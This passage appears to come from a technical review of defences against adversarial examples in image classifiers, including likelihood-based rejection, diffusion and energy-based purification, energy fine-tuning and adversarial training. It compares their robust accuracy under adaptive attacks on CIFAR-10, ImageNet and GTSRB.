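| Training limit ε | MNIST, clean ELBO | MNIST, guaranteed | CIFAR-10, clean ELBO | CIFAR-10, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
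| 0 | −28.4 | none | −76.1 | none |
| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

The CIFAR-10 pictures that the most robust models generated were little more than blurs.

The proof covers only attacks that lower a picture's likelihood. Condessa and Kolter leave attacks that raise it to future work, partly because describing every picture that does not belong to the data is hard. An attacker may therefore still be able to get unfamiliar pictures accepted, even when the guarantee prevents ordinary ones from being rejected.

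It also makes adversarial examples harder to detect. If a detector accepts every picture with log p(x) above some threshold, and the guaranteed level for a picture of a frog is above that threshold, then the detector also accepts every small alteration of the frog, including those that a separate classifier labels "truck". A density that barely changes under small perturbations can't be used to detect them. The flows that Pope and colleagues made more robust have the same problem.

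### Better likelihoods and robustness

Perhaps the early density models were not good enough. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) tested this possibility with a much better one, a score-based model. This is a diffusion model that learns the gradient of the log-density at many levels of noise. It can compute log p(x|y) by following a picture along a deterministic path to pure noise and adding up the changes in volume along the way. The classifier does this for each of the ten labels and picks the label with the highest result.

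Earlier generative classifiers for CIFAR-10 had seemed to trade accuracy against likelihood. This one did well on both:

| Generative classifier | Clean accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible network | 67.30% | 4.34 |
| Glow | 84.00% | 3.53 |
| Normalising flow | 89.73% | 5.25 |
| Score-based | 95.04% | 3.11 |

The score-based model also corrected a known fault in some earlier models, which had assigned a higher likelihood to a blend of two photographs than to either original. It gave blends a lower likelihood than the originals.

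None of this made the model robust. Projected gradient descent reduced its accuracy to 0%, both with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value and with an L2 limit of 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues attacked only 216 pictures, because one gradient computation took about 90 minutes, but a score of zero on 216 pictures is still strong evidence. On corrupted pictures, the model scored 76.2% and an ordinary Wide ResNet scored 74.4%. The advantage came from noisy pictures, which resemble a diffusion model's training inputs. Without them, the Wide ResNet scored 80.2% and the model scored 75.7%.

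Generative classifiers had resisted attacks on handwritten digits. One explanation from Zimmermann and colleagues is that Euclidean distance measures the difference between two images sensibly for digits but poorly for photographs. Another is that robustness requires a code with few dimensions, while a diffusion model's code has as many dimensions as the image.

A later diffusion-based classifier did far better. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), Chen and colleagues report 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks at 8/255. But their classifier alters the picture to raise its likelihood before comparing the labels. That alteration is a form of purification, so the result doesn't show that a good density model is enough by itself.

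Training a density model jointly with a classifier does not seem to help either. *Robustness of Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Models* (Turan, 2022) connected a ResNet-18 to a variational autoencoder and varied the weight on classification from 1 to 100,000. When the hybrids were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, log p(x) had an AUROC of only 0.26 to 0.32, so they usually assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar pictures. The AUROC for their label probabilities reached about 0.84. When the hybrids were trained on house numbers, log p(x) had an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.998 against CIFAR-100, which fits the pattern that smooth pictures get high likelihoods whatever the model was trained on.

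Turan measured robustness with the one-step fast gradient sign method, a weak test, and the hybrids were still no more robust than a plain ResNet-18. With a step of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the hybrids' accuracy was between 54.5% and 57.3%, compared with 57.5% for the ResNet-18.

### Signals other than the likelihood

A density model provides more information than p(x) alone. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov (2025) uses two other signals from variational autoencoders. One is how much a picture's log-likelihood varies across many sets of decoder weights sampled from an approximate posterior. In Glazunov's tests, scores based on this variation detected unfamiliar pictures better than several existing scores, including the typicality test.

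The second signal is where a picture's code falls. The codes of ordinary pictures fill only parts of the code space, and Glazunov found that the codes of unfamiliar pictures mostly fall in the empty regions, or "holes", between those parts. The codes of adversarial pictures tended to fall there too, and an algorithm based on this could distinguish ordinary, unfamiliar and adversarial pictures.

This is more promising than a likelihood threshold, but an adaptive attack could target both signals, much as Feng and colleagues made Bayesian classifiers' uncertainty misleading.

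## Can an unlikely input be corrected instead of rejected?

Purification requires less of the density model than rejection does. A rejection threshold compares a picture's energy with the energies of unrelated pictures, and that comparison failed for house numbers. Purification compares a picture only with its close neighbours and gives the classifier a likelier one, so the classifier may label an attacked picture of a frog as a frog again.

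### Purification as inference

Suppose that the observed picture x′ is a clean picture x plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² on each pixel value. If the prior over clean pictures is a Gibbs distribution, Bayes' rule gives

p(x|x′) ∝ exp(−E(x)/T) · exp(−‖x′ − x‖² / 2σ²)

The most probable clean picture is the one that minimises

E(x)/T + ‖x′ − x‖² / 2σ²

As before, Z drops out. The energy term pulls the answer towards likely pictures, and the distance term holds it near the observed one.

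A one-dimensional case shows the balance. Let the "picture" be a single number with E(x) = x²/2, T = 1, σ² = 0.5 and x′ = 3. The quantity to minimise is x²/2 + (3 − x)². Its slope is x − 2(3 − x), which is zero at x = 2. For other settings, the answer is x′ · T/(T + σ²):

| Temperature T | Noise variance σ² | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.67 |
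| 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the ratio σ²/T matters. A low temperature or a high assumed noise variance moves the answer further towards the prior's favourite value, 0.

If an attacker added 1 to a clean value of 2, the correction in the first row removes the attack exactly. The same correction would erase a third of a genuine but unusual feature if the clean value was 3. Nothing in x′ distinguishes the two cases, so any setting that removes larger perturbations also removes more real detail.

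Photographs make the task easier in one respect, because they vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In a direction where the data have variance λ, the energy is x²/(2λ), and at T = 1 purification keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of any displacement. With σ² = 0.5, it keeps 99.5% if λ is 100 but only 2% if λ is 0.01. If photographs lie near a surface, purification should therefore remove changes that move an image off that surface and preserve most changes along it. An attacker who knows this can look for a change along the surface.

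### Searching for a likelier picture

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used their PixelCNN to correct pictures as well as test them. They replaced the distance penalty with a hard limit and looked for the most likely picture in which no pixel value differs from the input's by more than ε_defend. In the one-dimensional example, a limit of 1 also gives 2, but a limit of 3 gives 0. Song and colleagues warn that too large a limit would turn every input into the same most likely picture. The most likely pictures that Nalisnick and colleagues found for Glow were flat patches of colour.

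Nobody can carry out this search exactly. A standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the picture less likely. PixelDefend instead goes through the pixel values in order and sets each one to the most probable value within the limit, given the values it has already set.

On CIFAR-10, when PixelDefend could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels, it lowered an ordinary ResNet's accuracy on unattacked images from 92% to 85%. Under the strongest attack tried, it raised accuracy from 7% to 71% when the attack could change each value by up to 2 levels, from 0% to 46% at 8 levels, and from 0% to 24% at 16.

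These attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the purification. Song and colleagues gave three reasons why an attack on both would be hard. First, gradients vanished when propagated back through the long purification process. Second, generating 100 attacked pictures took about ten hours, and none of them fooled the defence. Third, Song and colleagues expected the directions that fool the classifier to be mostly unrelated to those that raise the likelihood, since the two models were trained separately. But the first two reasons only show that one kind of search is difficult, which is weak evidence about whether adversarial examples exist.

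Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around this problem simply in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Their technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the purification normally but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. That function usually returns its input unchanged, which is roughly right because purification is supposed to change a picture only slightly. At a limit of about 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy with PixelDefend to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

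### Long runs of an energy-based model

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, sampled instead of searching for the minimum. They trained an energy-based model without labels, separately from an ordinary Wide ResNet classifier. To purify a picture, they started from it and took 1,500 Langevin steps of the kind JEM uses. Each step added noise with standard deviation τ = 0.01 and moved down the energy gradient with the matching step size, τ²/2.

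The method has no distance penalty, so only the limited number of steps keeps the result close to the input. If it ran forever, the result would no longer depend on the input or its class. The method therefore needs enough steps for the attack to fade, but few enough that an image of a frog still shows a frog.

A Gaussian model shows why such a range can exist. In a direction with variance λ, the share of a displacement that remains after K steps is about exp(−Kτ²/2λ). With a variance of 0.01, 95% remains after ten steps and less than 0.1% after 1,500. With a variance of 1, 93% still remains after 1,500 steps.

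Hill and colleagues also found that robustness depended on run length. Runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, which may explain why the short refinement in JEM helped so little. Long runs need a model whose samples stay realistic, but samples from most energy-based models gradually become oversaturated. Hill and colleagues avoided this by training first with Adam and then with plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate.

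The main test combined BPDA with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the attack over several random runs of the defence. The attack used 15 purified copies per step, and the defence averaged the logits of 150 copies. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 84.12%. Robust accuracy was 54.90%, compared with 45.8% for standard adversarial training and 56.43% for TRADES. An attack on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 78.91%, so the attack that accounted for purification lowered it by a further 24 points.

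### Adding noise and removing it

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) replaced the energy function with a score network, which estimates the gradient of log p for noisy images. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the input, then follows the estimated gradient for a few steps. Training requires no sampling because the network learns the score by learning to remove noise.

The link between the two tasks is Tweedie's formula. If y is a clean picture plus noise of variance σ², the average clean picture given y is

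y + σ² · score(y)

In the one-dimensional example, the noisy values have variance 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the score at 3 is −3/1.5 = −2. The formula gives 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same answer as before, because the mean of a Gaussian is also its most probable value. For photographs the two can differ, and the average of many plausible pictures tends to be blurred.

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022. It uses a full diffusion model to add noise up to a chosen level and then remove it in many small steps, each of which needs only a small correction. They proved that clean and attacked pictures become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But noise alone isn't enough to hide the attack. An attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture by a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The noise would need a standard deviation of 1.74 on every pixel value to spread that far in the attack's direction, which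 is more than the whole range from black to white. At lower noise levels, the denoising has to remove what remains of the attack, and at higher levels it may change what the picture shows.

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Later tests showed that this figure was too high.

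### Why purification looked stronger than it was

Randomness is one obstacle to a fair test, as it was with Adv-BNN, because a single run gives an unreliable gradient. Averaging over 20 runs reduces the random error by a factor of about 4.5, but every step then takes 20 times as much computation. Averaging can also hide weaknesses. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that a global average makes attacks on diffusion purification ineffective, and they attack selected vulnerable runs instead.

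They also point out that testing each picture once understates the risk if an attacker can submit it again. A picture that fools the classifier in one run in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Averaging many runs before choosing a label, as Hill and colleagues do, reduces this risk but takes more computation.

The length of the computation also makes the attack harder, because the gradient passes back through every denoising step and each step multiplies it. If 100 steps each shrink it by a tenth, less than 0.003% is left. The attacker also has to store the intermediate results of every step or compute them again. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lists this depth, the memory use and the randomness as the reasons even advanced attacks had failed. Researchers therefore used approximate gradients, but a poor approximation weakens the attack without making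 the classifier more robust.

Lee and Kim re-tested these defences in 2023. For DiffPure, they replaced the original gradient approximation with a surrogate that runs the denoising in fewer, longer steps, so that the attack could differentiate through all of it. They combined this with projected gradient descent and EOT. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Lee and Kim's results for a Wide ResNet at 8/255. The table shows them beside the figures from weaker attacks.

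| Defence | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46% (ignores purification) | 9% (BPDA) |
| Score-based purification | 66.91% (BPDA and EOT) | 33.48% (full gradients and EOT) |
| DiffPure | 70.64% (AutoAttack, original gradients) | 46.84% (surrogate gradients and EOT) |

BPDA had broken PixelDefend, but it was a poor test of DiffPure, which kept 81.45% accuracy. DiffPure kept 63.06% in a rerun of AutoAttack. Both figures are well above its accuracy under projected gradient descent. AutoAttack is the standard test for adversarially trained networks, but it seems to be too weak for random purification. Hill and colleagues relied on BPDA, so their 54.90% may also be too high.

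A separate test supports the lower figure for DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack that uses many iterations and EOT samples and computes the full gradient, recomputing intermediate results to save memory. With 100 denoising steps, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83% when the steps included fresh noise and 41.21% when they did not. With ten steps, clean accuracy was lower in both versions and robust accuracy was 41.02% in each, so the extra steps mostly helped accuracy on clean images.

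Other purification methods did no better. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, list seven earlier methods whose robust accuracy ranged from 4.56% to 47.70% under per-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. Their own method scored 58.4%. It trains a fast denoiser on attacked images as well as noisy ones, so it depends more on the classifier than DiffPure does.

### More noise, with a correction

Lee and Kim also proposed a purification method, which runs the diffusion model eight times while gradually raising the noise. It reached 55.82% under their attack. Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense (NADD) gets its improvement from a single run with much more noise. Nguyen and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of up to 16, several times the full brightness range, and steer the denoising back towards the input.

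1. Choose a random direction and a random distance between κ_min and κ_max, and shift the input by that much. The result is the target.
2. At each denoising step, take a weighted average of the diffusion model's usual result and the target.
3. Reduce the target's weight as the noise falls, and set it to zero once the noise level is below about 0.6.
4. Optionally add a little fresh noise at each step.

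The target lies in a ring around the input because a target too close to the input would restore the attack. Stopping the correction early matters for the same reason. When Nguyen and colleagues let the correction run to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero.

They also prove that the picture is likely to stay within κ_max of the input. The proof is much weaker for the inner edge of the ring, so the evidence for the ring is experimental. With 38 steps, the proof guarantees only about a 0.5% chance that the picture is at least κ_min away from the input, and only if κ_min is below about 0.005.

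NADD needs so few steps that the attack can compute full gradients. On 512 CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 59.52% under 200 steps of projected gradient descent with 20 EOT samples, and 71.09% under AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues note that the AutoAttack figure beats adversarial training, whose best result with the same classifier design was 63.38%. But robust accuracy is determined by the strongest attack, here projected gradient descent, and under it NADD is about four points behind. At an L2 limit of 0.5, NADD is slightly ahead, at 81.03% to 78.80%.

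On ImageNet, they report a record of 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 42.15% for Lee and Kim. However, Lee and Kim used projected gradient descent with EOT, so the two results may come from different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the choice of attack can change NADD's score by more than ten points.

### Purification without randomness

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, remove the randomness so that nobody can mistake it for robustness. Their method looks for a nearby picture from which a score network removes noise especially well. It minimises

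R(x) = average over ξ of ‖ξ + σ · score(x + σξ)‖²

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. A perfect guess at the noise would make R zero. In the one-dimensional example, R = (1 + σ²x²)/(1 + σ²)², which is lowest at x = 0, the peak of the density. More generally, for small σ,

R(x) ≈ n + σ² ‖score(x)‖² + 2σ² · (total curvature of log p at x)

where n is the number of pixel values. The score is zero at peaks, troughs and saddle points alike. The curvature is negative at a peak, so R favours peaks over the other two.

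The search takes one step at each of 232 noise levels, from high to low, and stays within a Euclidean distance of 2 to 3 from the input. Errors in the score network can create narrow false minima. To avoid them, each step first moves a distance of 1.5 in the direction that raises R most, then uses the gradient at that point. This technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, steers the search towards flat regions. The search estimates the average from four noise samples per level, using fixed random seeds so that the samples are the same every time.

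Hoang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against 20-step attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. The BPDA attacker knows the classifier, the purification method and the seeds.

| Search radius | Clean | Attack on the classifier only | BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

A larger radius lowers clean accuracy but increases robustness, as a higher noise variance does in the derivation. At the largest radius, accuracy on 1,000 pictures was still 67.9% under a 200-step attack.

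For comparison, Hoang and colleagues cite tests of diffusion purification in which the attacker also knew the random numbers. Two versions of DiffPure kept only 16.8% and 4.98% of labels correct, and a version with extra training kept 39.16%. Much of the protection therefore depended on fresh random numbers. A real defender can keep drawing them, so these figures are a lower limit on accuracy against that attack.

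Fixing the seeds doesn't make the gradients accurate, though. All the attacks on PurSAMERE's purification used BPDA, and DiffPure scored 81.45% under BPDA but 46.84% under an attack with a better gradient. The 200-step comparison is also uneven, because it labels DiffPure's 42.2%, a figure taken from *ADBM*, as a BPDA result, although the attack described in *ADBM* uses full gradients. An attack that differentiates through PurSAMERE's 232 steps would be a fairer test. The classifier was also trained on both purified and ordinary pictures, so these results don't show how well the method protects an existing classifier without retraining.

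### Perturbations that are not additive

The derivation at the start assumed that an attacker adds something to the picture. But blurring the picture, covering part of it or bending it can change many pixel values greatly while leaving a traffic sign legible, and the squared-distance penalty for such changes is very large. If the designer weakens the penalty enough to allow them, purification can change the picture's class.

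Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, model the perturbation separately. Let f(x, ε) be the picture that results from applying a perturbation with parameters ε, such as a blur kernel, to a clean picture x. Bayes' rule then gives

p(x, ε|x′) ∝ p(x) · p(ε) · p(x′|x, ε)

A diffusion model supplies an approximation to log p(x). The prior over perturbations is a Gibbs distribution, p(ε) ∝ exp(−φ(ε)), whose energy φ is lowest when the perturbation does nothing. NAPPure starts from the observed picture and no perturbation, then adjusts x and ε in turn for 500 steps to minimise

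(denoising error of x) + λ₁ φ(ε) + λ₂ ‖x′ − f(x, ε)‖²

If the perturbation is additive and φ is its squared length, choosing the best ε for a given x reduces the last two terms to [λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂)] · ‖x′ − x‖². This is the distance penalty from the original derivation, with λ₁ and λ₂ determining the noise variance.

Accuracy depends heavily on the weights. In a tuning test with distorted traffic signs and λ₂ = 5, accuracy was 44% with no prior on the perturbation, 57% at λ₁ = 0.01 and 6% at λ₁ = 1. The method introduced new distortions when the prior was too weak and left the old ones in place when it was too strong.

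The main test used 512 pictures from GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Nan and colleagues attacked each defence with APGD, using full knowledge of how the defence worked. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.42% | 13.67% | 1.56% | 3.12% |
| Adversarial training | 61.72% | 19.92% | 19.72% | 47.85% |
| DiffPure | 61.52% | 46.29% | 21.88% | 60.74% |
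| NAPPure, type of attack known | 86.91% | 74.22% | 51.37% | 83.20% |
| NAPPure, one of four types | 76.17% | 57.23% | 37.37% | 66.40% |

The adversarial training also used the matching type of attack. NAPPure's advantage is largest when the kind of change to undo is specified in advance. The version in the last row has to allow for all four kinds, and it leads DiffPure by less than six points against additive attacks. Its lead was larger when a single attack combined all four kinds at reduced strength, with 54.49% compared with 30.00% for DiffPure.

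These scores are probably too high. On CIFAR-10, Nan and colleagues report 79.10% for DiffPure against additive attacks at 8/255, where Lee and Kim measured 46.84%. Nan and colleagues used a newer diffusion model, but a gap of 32 points suggests their attack was too weak to test purification properly. They used the same attack to measure NAPPure's 82.81%, and NAPPure's 500 steps make accurate gradients even harder to compute. The traffic-sign results still support modelling the perturbation explicitly, but a stronger attack could shrink NAPPure's lead.

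## What does each route cost, and which holds up better under attack?

Most of the papers so far test only one route, each with its own classifiers and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct comparison. It uses the marginal energy of a classifier's logits both as a score on a frozen network and as a penalty during training.

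### The same energy on both routes

Their network was a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For the frozen version, they computed E(x) from the existing logits and chose a threshold that 95% of ordinary test pictures passed. They then counted how many pictures also passed from six other collections, one of textures, one of house numbers and four of scenes.

Energy can separate pictures that get nearly the same confidence. In one pair, the network gave a CIFAR-10 picture a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. At T = 1, this difference makes the house number 59 times less likely under the Gibbs distribution. Higher temperatures made detection worse. At a very high T, the energy is close to a constant minus the average logit, so it no longer shows whether any class stands out.

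For the training version, they trained the same network for ten more epochs and added this penalty to the classification loss:

0.1 × [average over training pictures of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outside pictures of max(0, m_out − E(x))²]

The outside pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, without any that also appear in CIFAR. The margins m_in and m_out set the gap between the two groups. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a training picture at −20 adds 9 to the bracket and an outside picture at −7 adds 4, while pictures already beyond their margins add nothing. (The paper prints the candidate values for the two margins the other way round, but then any energy between them would cost nothing and no gap would form.)

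The table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that each method accepted, averaged over the six collections, and its error rate on ordinary test pictures.

| Method | Retrains the classifier | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-10, test error | CIFAR-100, accepted | CIFAR-100, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label confidence | No | 51.0% | 5.16% | 80.4% | 24.04% |
| Energy | No | 33.0% | 5.16% | 73.6% | 24.04% |
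| Gaussians over features | No | 37.1% | 5.16% | 54.0% | 24.04% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 8.5% | 5.32% | 58.1% | 24.30% |
| Energy with margins | Yes | 3.3% | 4.87% | 47.6% | 24.58% |

Training with the energy was far more effective than scoring with it, and it barely reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the test error fell slightly, although the paper's text gives it as 4.98% instead of 4.87%.

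But the trained versions also learned from outside pictures. Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to give equal label probabilities on the same pictures, accepted only 8.5% on CIFAR-10 without an energy term, so most of the gain there probably comes from the pictures. On CIFAR-100, the frozen network with Gaussians over its features beat Outlier Exposure. A fairer test would let a post-training method learn from the outside pictures too, as ProoD's discriminator does.

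The frozen energy also did better than JEM's, which took much more effort to train. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.91, compared with 0.67 for JEM, and training with margins raised it to 0.99. Ordinary training never fits the energy to the density of the inputs, though Liu and colleagues describe the two as aligned. The energy more likely works because training raises the correct logit on familiar pictures, which tends to lower their energy as a side effect.

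This experiment tests out-of-distribution detection rather than resistance to attack, because nobody altered the pictures to fool the network. Beadini and Masi's adaptive attack shows that an attacker can easily change this kind of energy on a frozen classifier.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that rejecting an attacked picture is not much easier than labelling it correctly. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject a picture. It is robust on a picture at distance ε if it labels the clean picture correctly and, for every picture within ε of it, either gives the correct label or rejects.

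The theorem says that a detector which is robust at distance ε on some share of pictures can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 on at least the same share. The classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on the picture x′, which may have been attacked. If the detector accepts x′, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search every picture within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.
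3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on a clean picture x of a frog, and an attacker changes the picture by at most ε/2 to produce x′. The search always finds a picture the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x′. Any picture it finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x. The detector correctly labels every picture it accepts in that range, so the answer is "frog". By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect two errors can correct one.

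The search is far too slow to be practical, since it would have to explore a whole ball in pixel space. Tramèr argues that the theorem is still a good check on strong claims. The construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. A surprisingly good detector therefore deserves as much doubt as the classifier it implies. This argument is less certain than the theorem, because purification gains some robustness from computation at test time, although it also needs a generative model.

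The check can be applied to the detection rates that Beadini and Masi reported on CIFAR-10 before they attacked their own detector. It rejected about 1.6% of clean pictures and missed about 1.6% of attacks. Suppose that the classifier also mislabels 5% of clean pictures. Even if the three kinds of error never overlap, 91.8% of pictures are free of all three. If the rates held for every attack up to 8/255, they would imply a classifier with 91.8% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best robust accuracy at 4/255 without extra data was about 79% in 2021, so a stronger attack was likely to defeat the detector, and Beadini and Masi's attack did.

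Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. One detector's claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Another was claimed to be robust on MNIST to changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

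The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects any picture within ε/2 of one it labels differently. This detector also rejects clean pictures near a class boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Mathematically proven results fit this relationship well. One classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector has 37% at 8/255. But the theorem needs a measure of distance, so it doesn't apply to unfamiliar pictures such as house numbers.

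### Robust accuracy under the same attack

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks classifiers by robust accuracy at fixed limits. It uses AutoAttack as the standard test, but accepts lower figures from adaptive attacks. It generally admits only classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at test time. These rules exclude most purification methods, so results for those methods have to come from their own papers.

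The leader on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a very large Wide ResNet from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The next table compares the leading adversarially trained networks with the methods described earlier, using only AutoAttack results at the same limits. A dash means there is no matching result.

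| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading adversarially trained network | 73.71% | 84.97% | 59.68% |
| EB-JDAT (trains an energy) | 66.12% | – | – |
| DAT (trains an energy) | – | 75.75% | – |
| RATIO with extra data (trains on outside pictures) | – | 78.79% | – |
| NADD (purification) | 71.09% | – | 44.23% |
| JEM with BBC (adds networks after training) | 15.5% | – | – |

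Adversarial training leads in all three columns, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the method because the training data also differed. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network on 300 million generated pictures, while EB-JDAT used only the ordinary training set. The generated pictures came from diffusion and similar models, so the leading training-time result also relies on a model of p(x), though only during training.

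NADD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 59.52% under the stronger attack described earlier, so it is not as close to the leader as it looks. Nguyen and colleagues also compared it with adversarially trained networks that were not the best of their design. Croce and colleagues list a Wide ResNet-28-10 at 67.73%, over four points above the one in that comparison. At an L2 limit of 0.5, another reaches 83.68%, so NADD's 81.03% no longer beats adversarial training.

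One post-training method, MeanSparse, does meet the benchmark's rules. It modifies a robust network so that small deviations of its features from their averages have no effect. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a MeanSparse network the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues list the same network at 73.10%. The lower figure is safer because a network's robust accuracy can be no higher than its accuracy under the strongest attack. Each of the benchmark's six MeanSparse networks has a robust accuracy 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than the best unmodified network of the same design.

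### The price of adversarial training

The usual ten-step attack makes each training step about nine times as expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their leading network on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. To predict what more computing power could achieve, they trained many smaller networks and fitted this formula to their losses:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

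N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are fitted constants. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated pictures. The loss cannot fall below E, so robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show, even within the 8/255 limit, so the original label was no longer right. Purification can't be expected to solve this, because the most likely nearby picture may belong to the new class.

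Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. About half of these matches are approximate.

| Benchmark | Average clean accuracy of robust classifiers | Average gap to a similar ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 91.79% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | 17.5 points |
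| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | 8.5 points |

The averages include many older networks. The current CIFAR-10 leader has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary Wide ResNet-28-10 in *RobustBench*. But that ordinary network is much smaller, and the best ordinary classifier of any design reaches 99.50%.

Post-training methods avoid much of the computation used in training but may add computation to every prediction. As a rough example, suppose ordinary training processes 10 million pictures, each taking as much computation as three predictions. Adversarial training would then add the equivalent of 240 million predictions. A purifier that runs 38 steps per picture, each taking as much computation as a prediction, would match that total after about 6.3 million pictures. Purification is therefore more attractive for a system that handles few pictures, or whose owner can't retrain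 it.

### The routes side by side

The table separates the two main post-training approaches, because their costs are so different.

| | Training-time methods | Rejection after training | Purification after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Required, though energy fine-tuning took only ten epochs | None | None in principle, but some methods also retrain the classifier |
| Training cost | About nine times the usual cost per step for adversarial training | None for the logit energy, otherwise a density model or discriminator | A generative model, unless one already exists |
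| Cost per prediction | Usually nothing extra | Very small for logits or features, larger for a separate density model | Often tens to thousands of extra network passes |
| Clean accuracy | Average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points for adversarial training, about half a point or less for energy fine-tuning | Labels stay the same, but a typical threshold rejects 5% of ordinary pictures | Often falls by several points |
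| Can correct a wrong label | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guarantees | Proven labels within small limits for some networks | Proven limits on confidence for CCU and ProoD | Mostly limits on how far the picture moves |
| Works on a model nobody can retrain | No | Yes | Yes |
| If the prior is wrong | Wrong labels without a warning, and the remedy is more training | Rejects good pictures or accepts bad ones, but the threshold is easy to change | May erase real detail or change the class |

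Some guarantees are weaker than they sound. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit on probabilistic robustness, which is the chance that a randomly perturbed copy of a picture keeps its correct label. Written out, their bound says that the share of copies with a wrong label is at most

(average loss over the copies) / (smallest loss at which an error can occur)

When the classifier makes an error, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 or less, so the loss is at least 0.69. If the average loss is 0.02, the classifier gets at most 2.9% of random copies wrong, but an attacker who searches for one of those copies may still find it.

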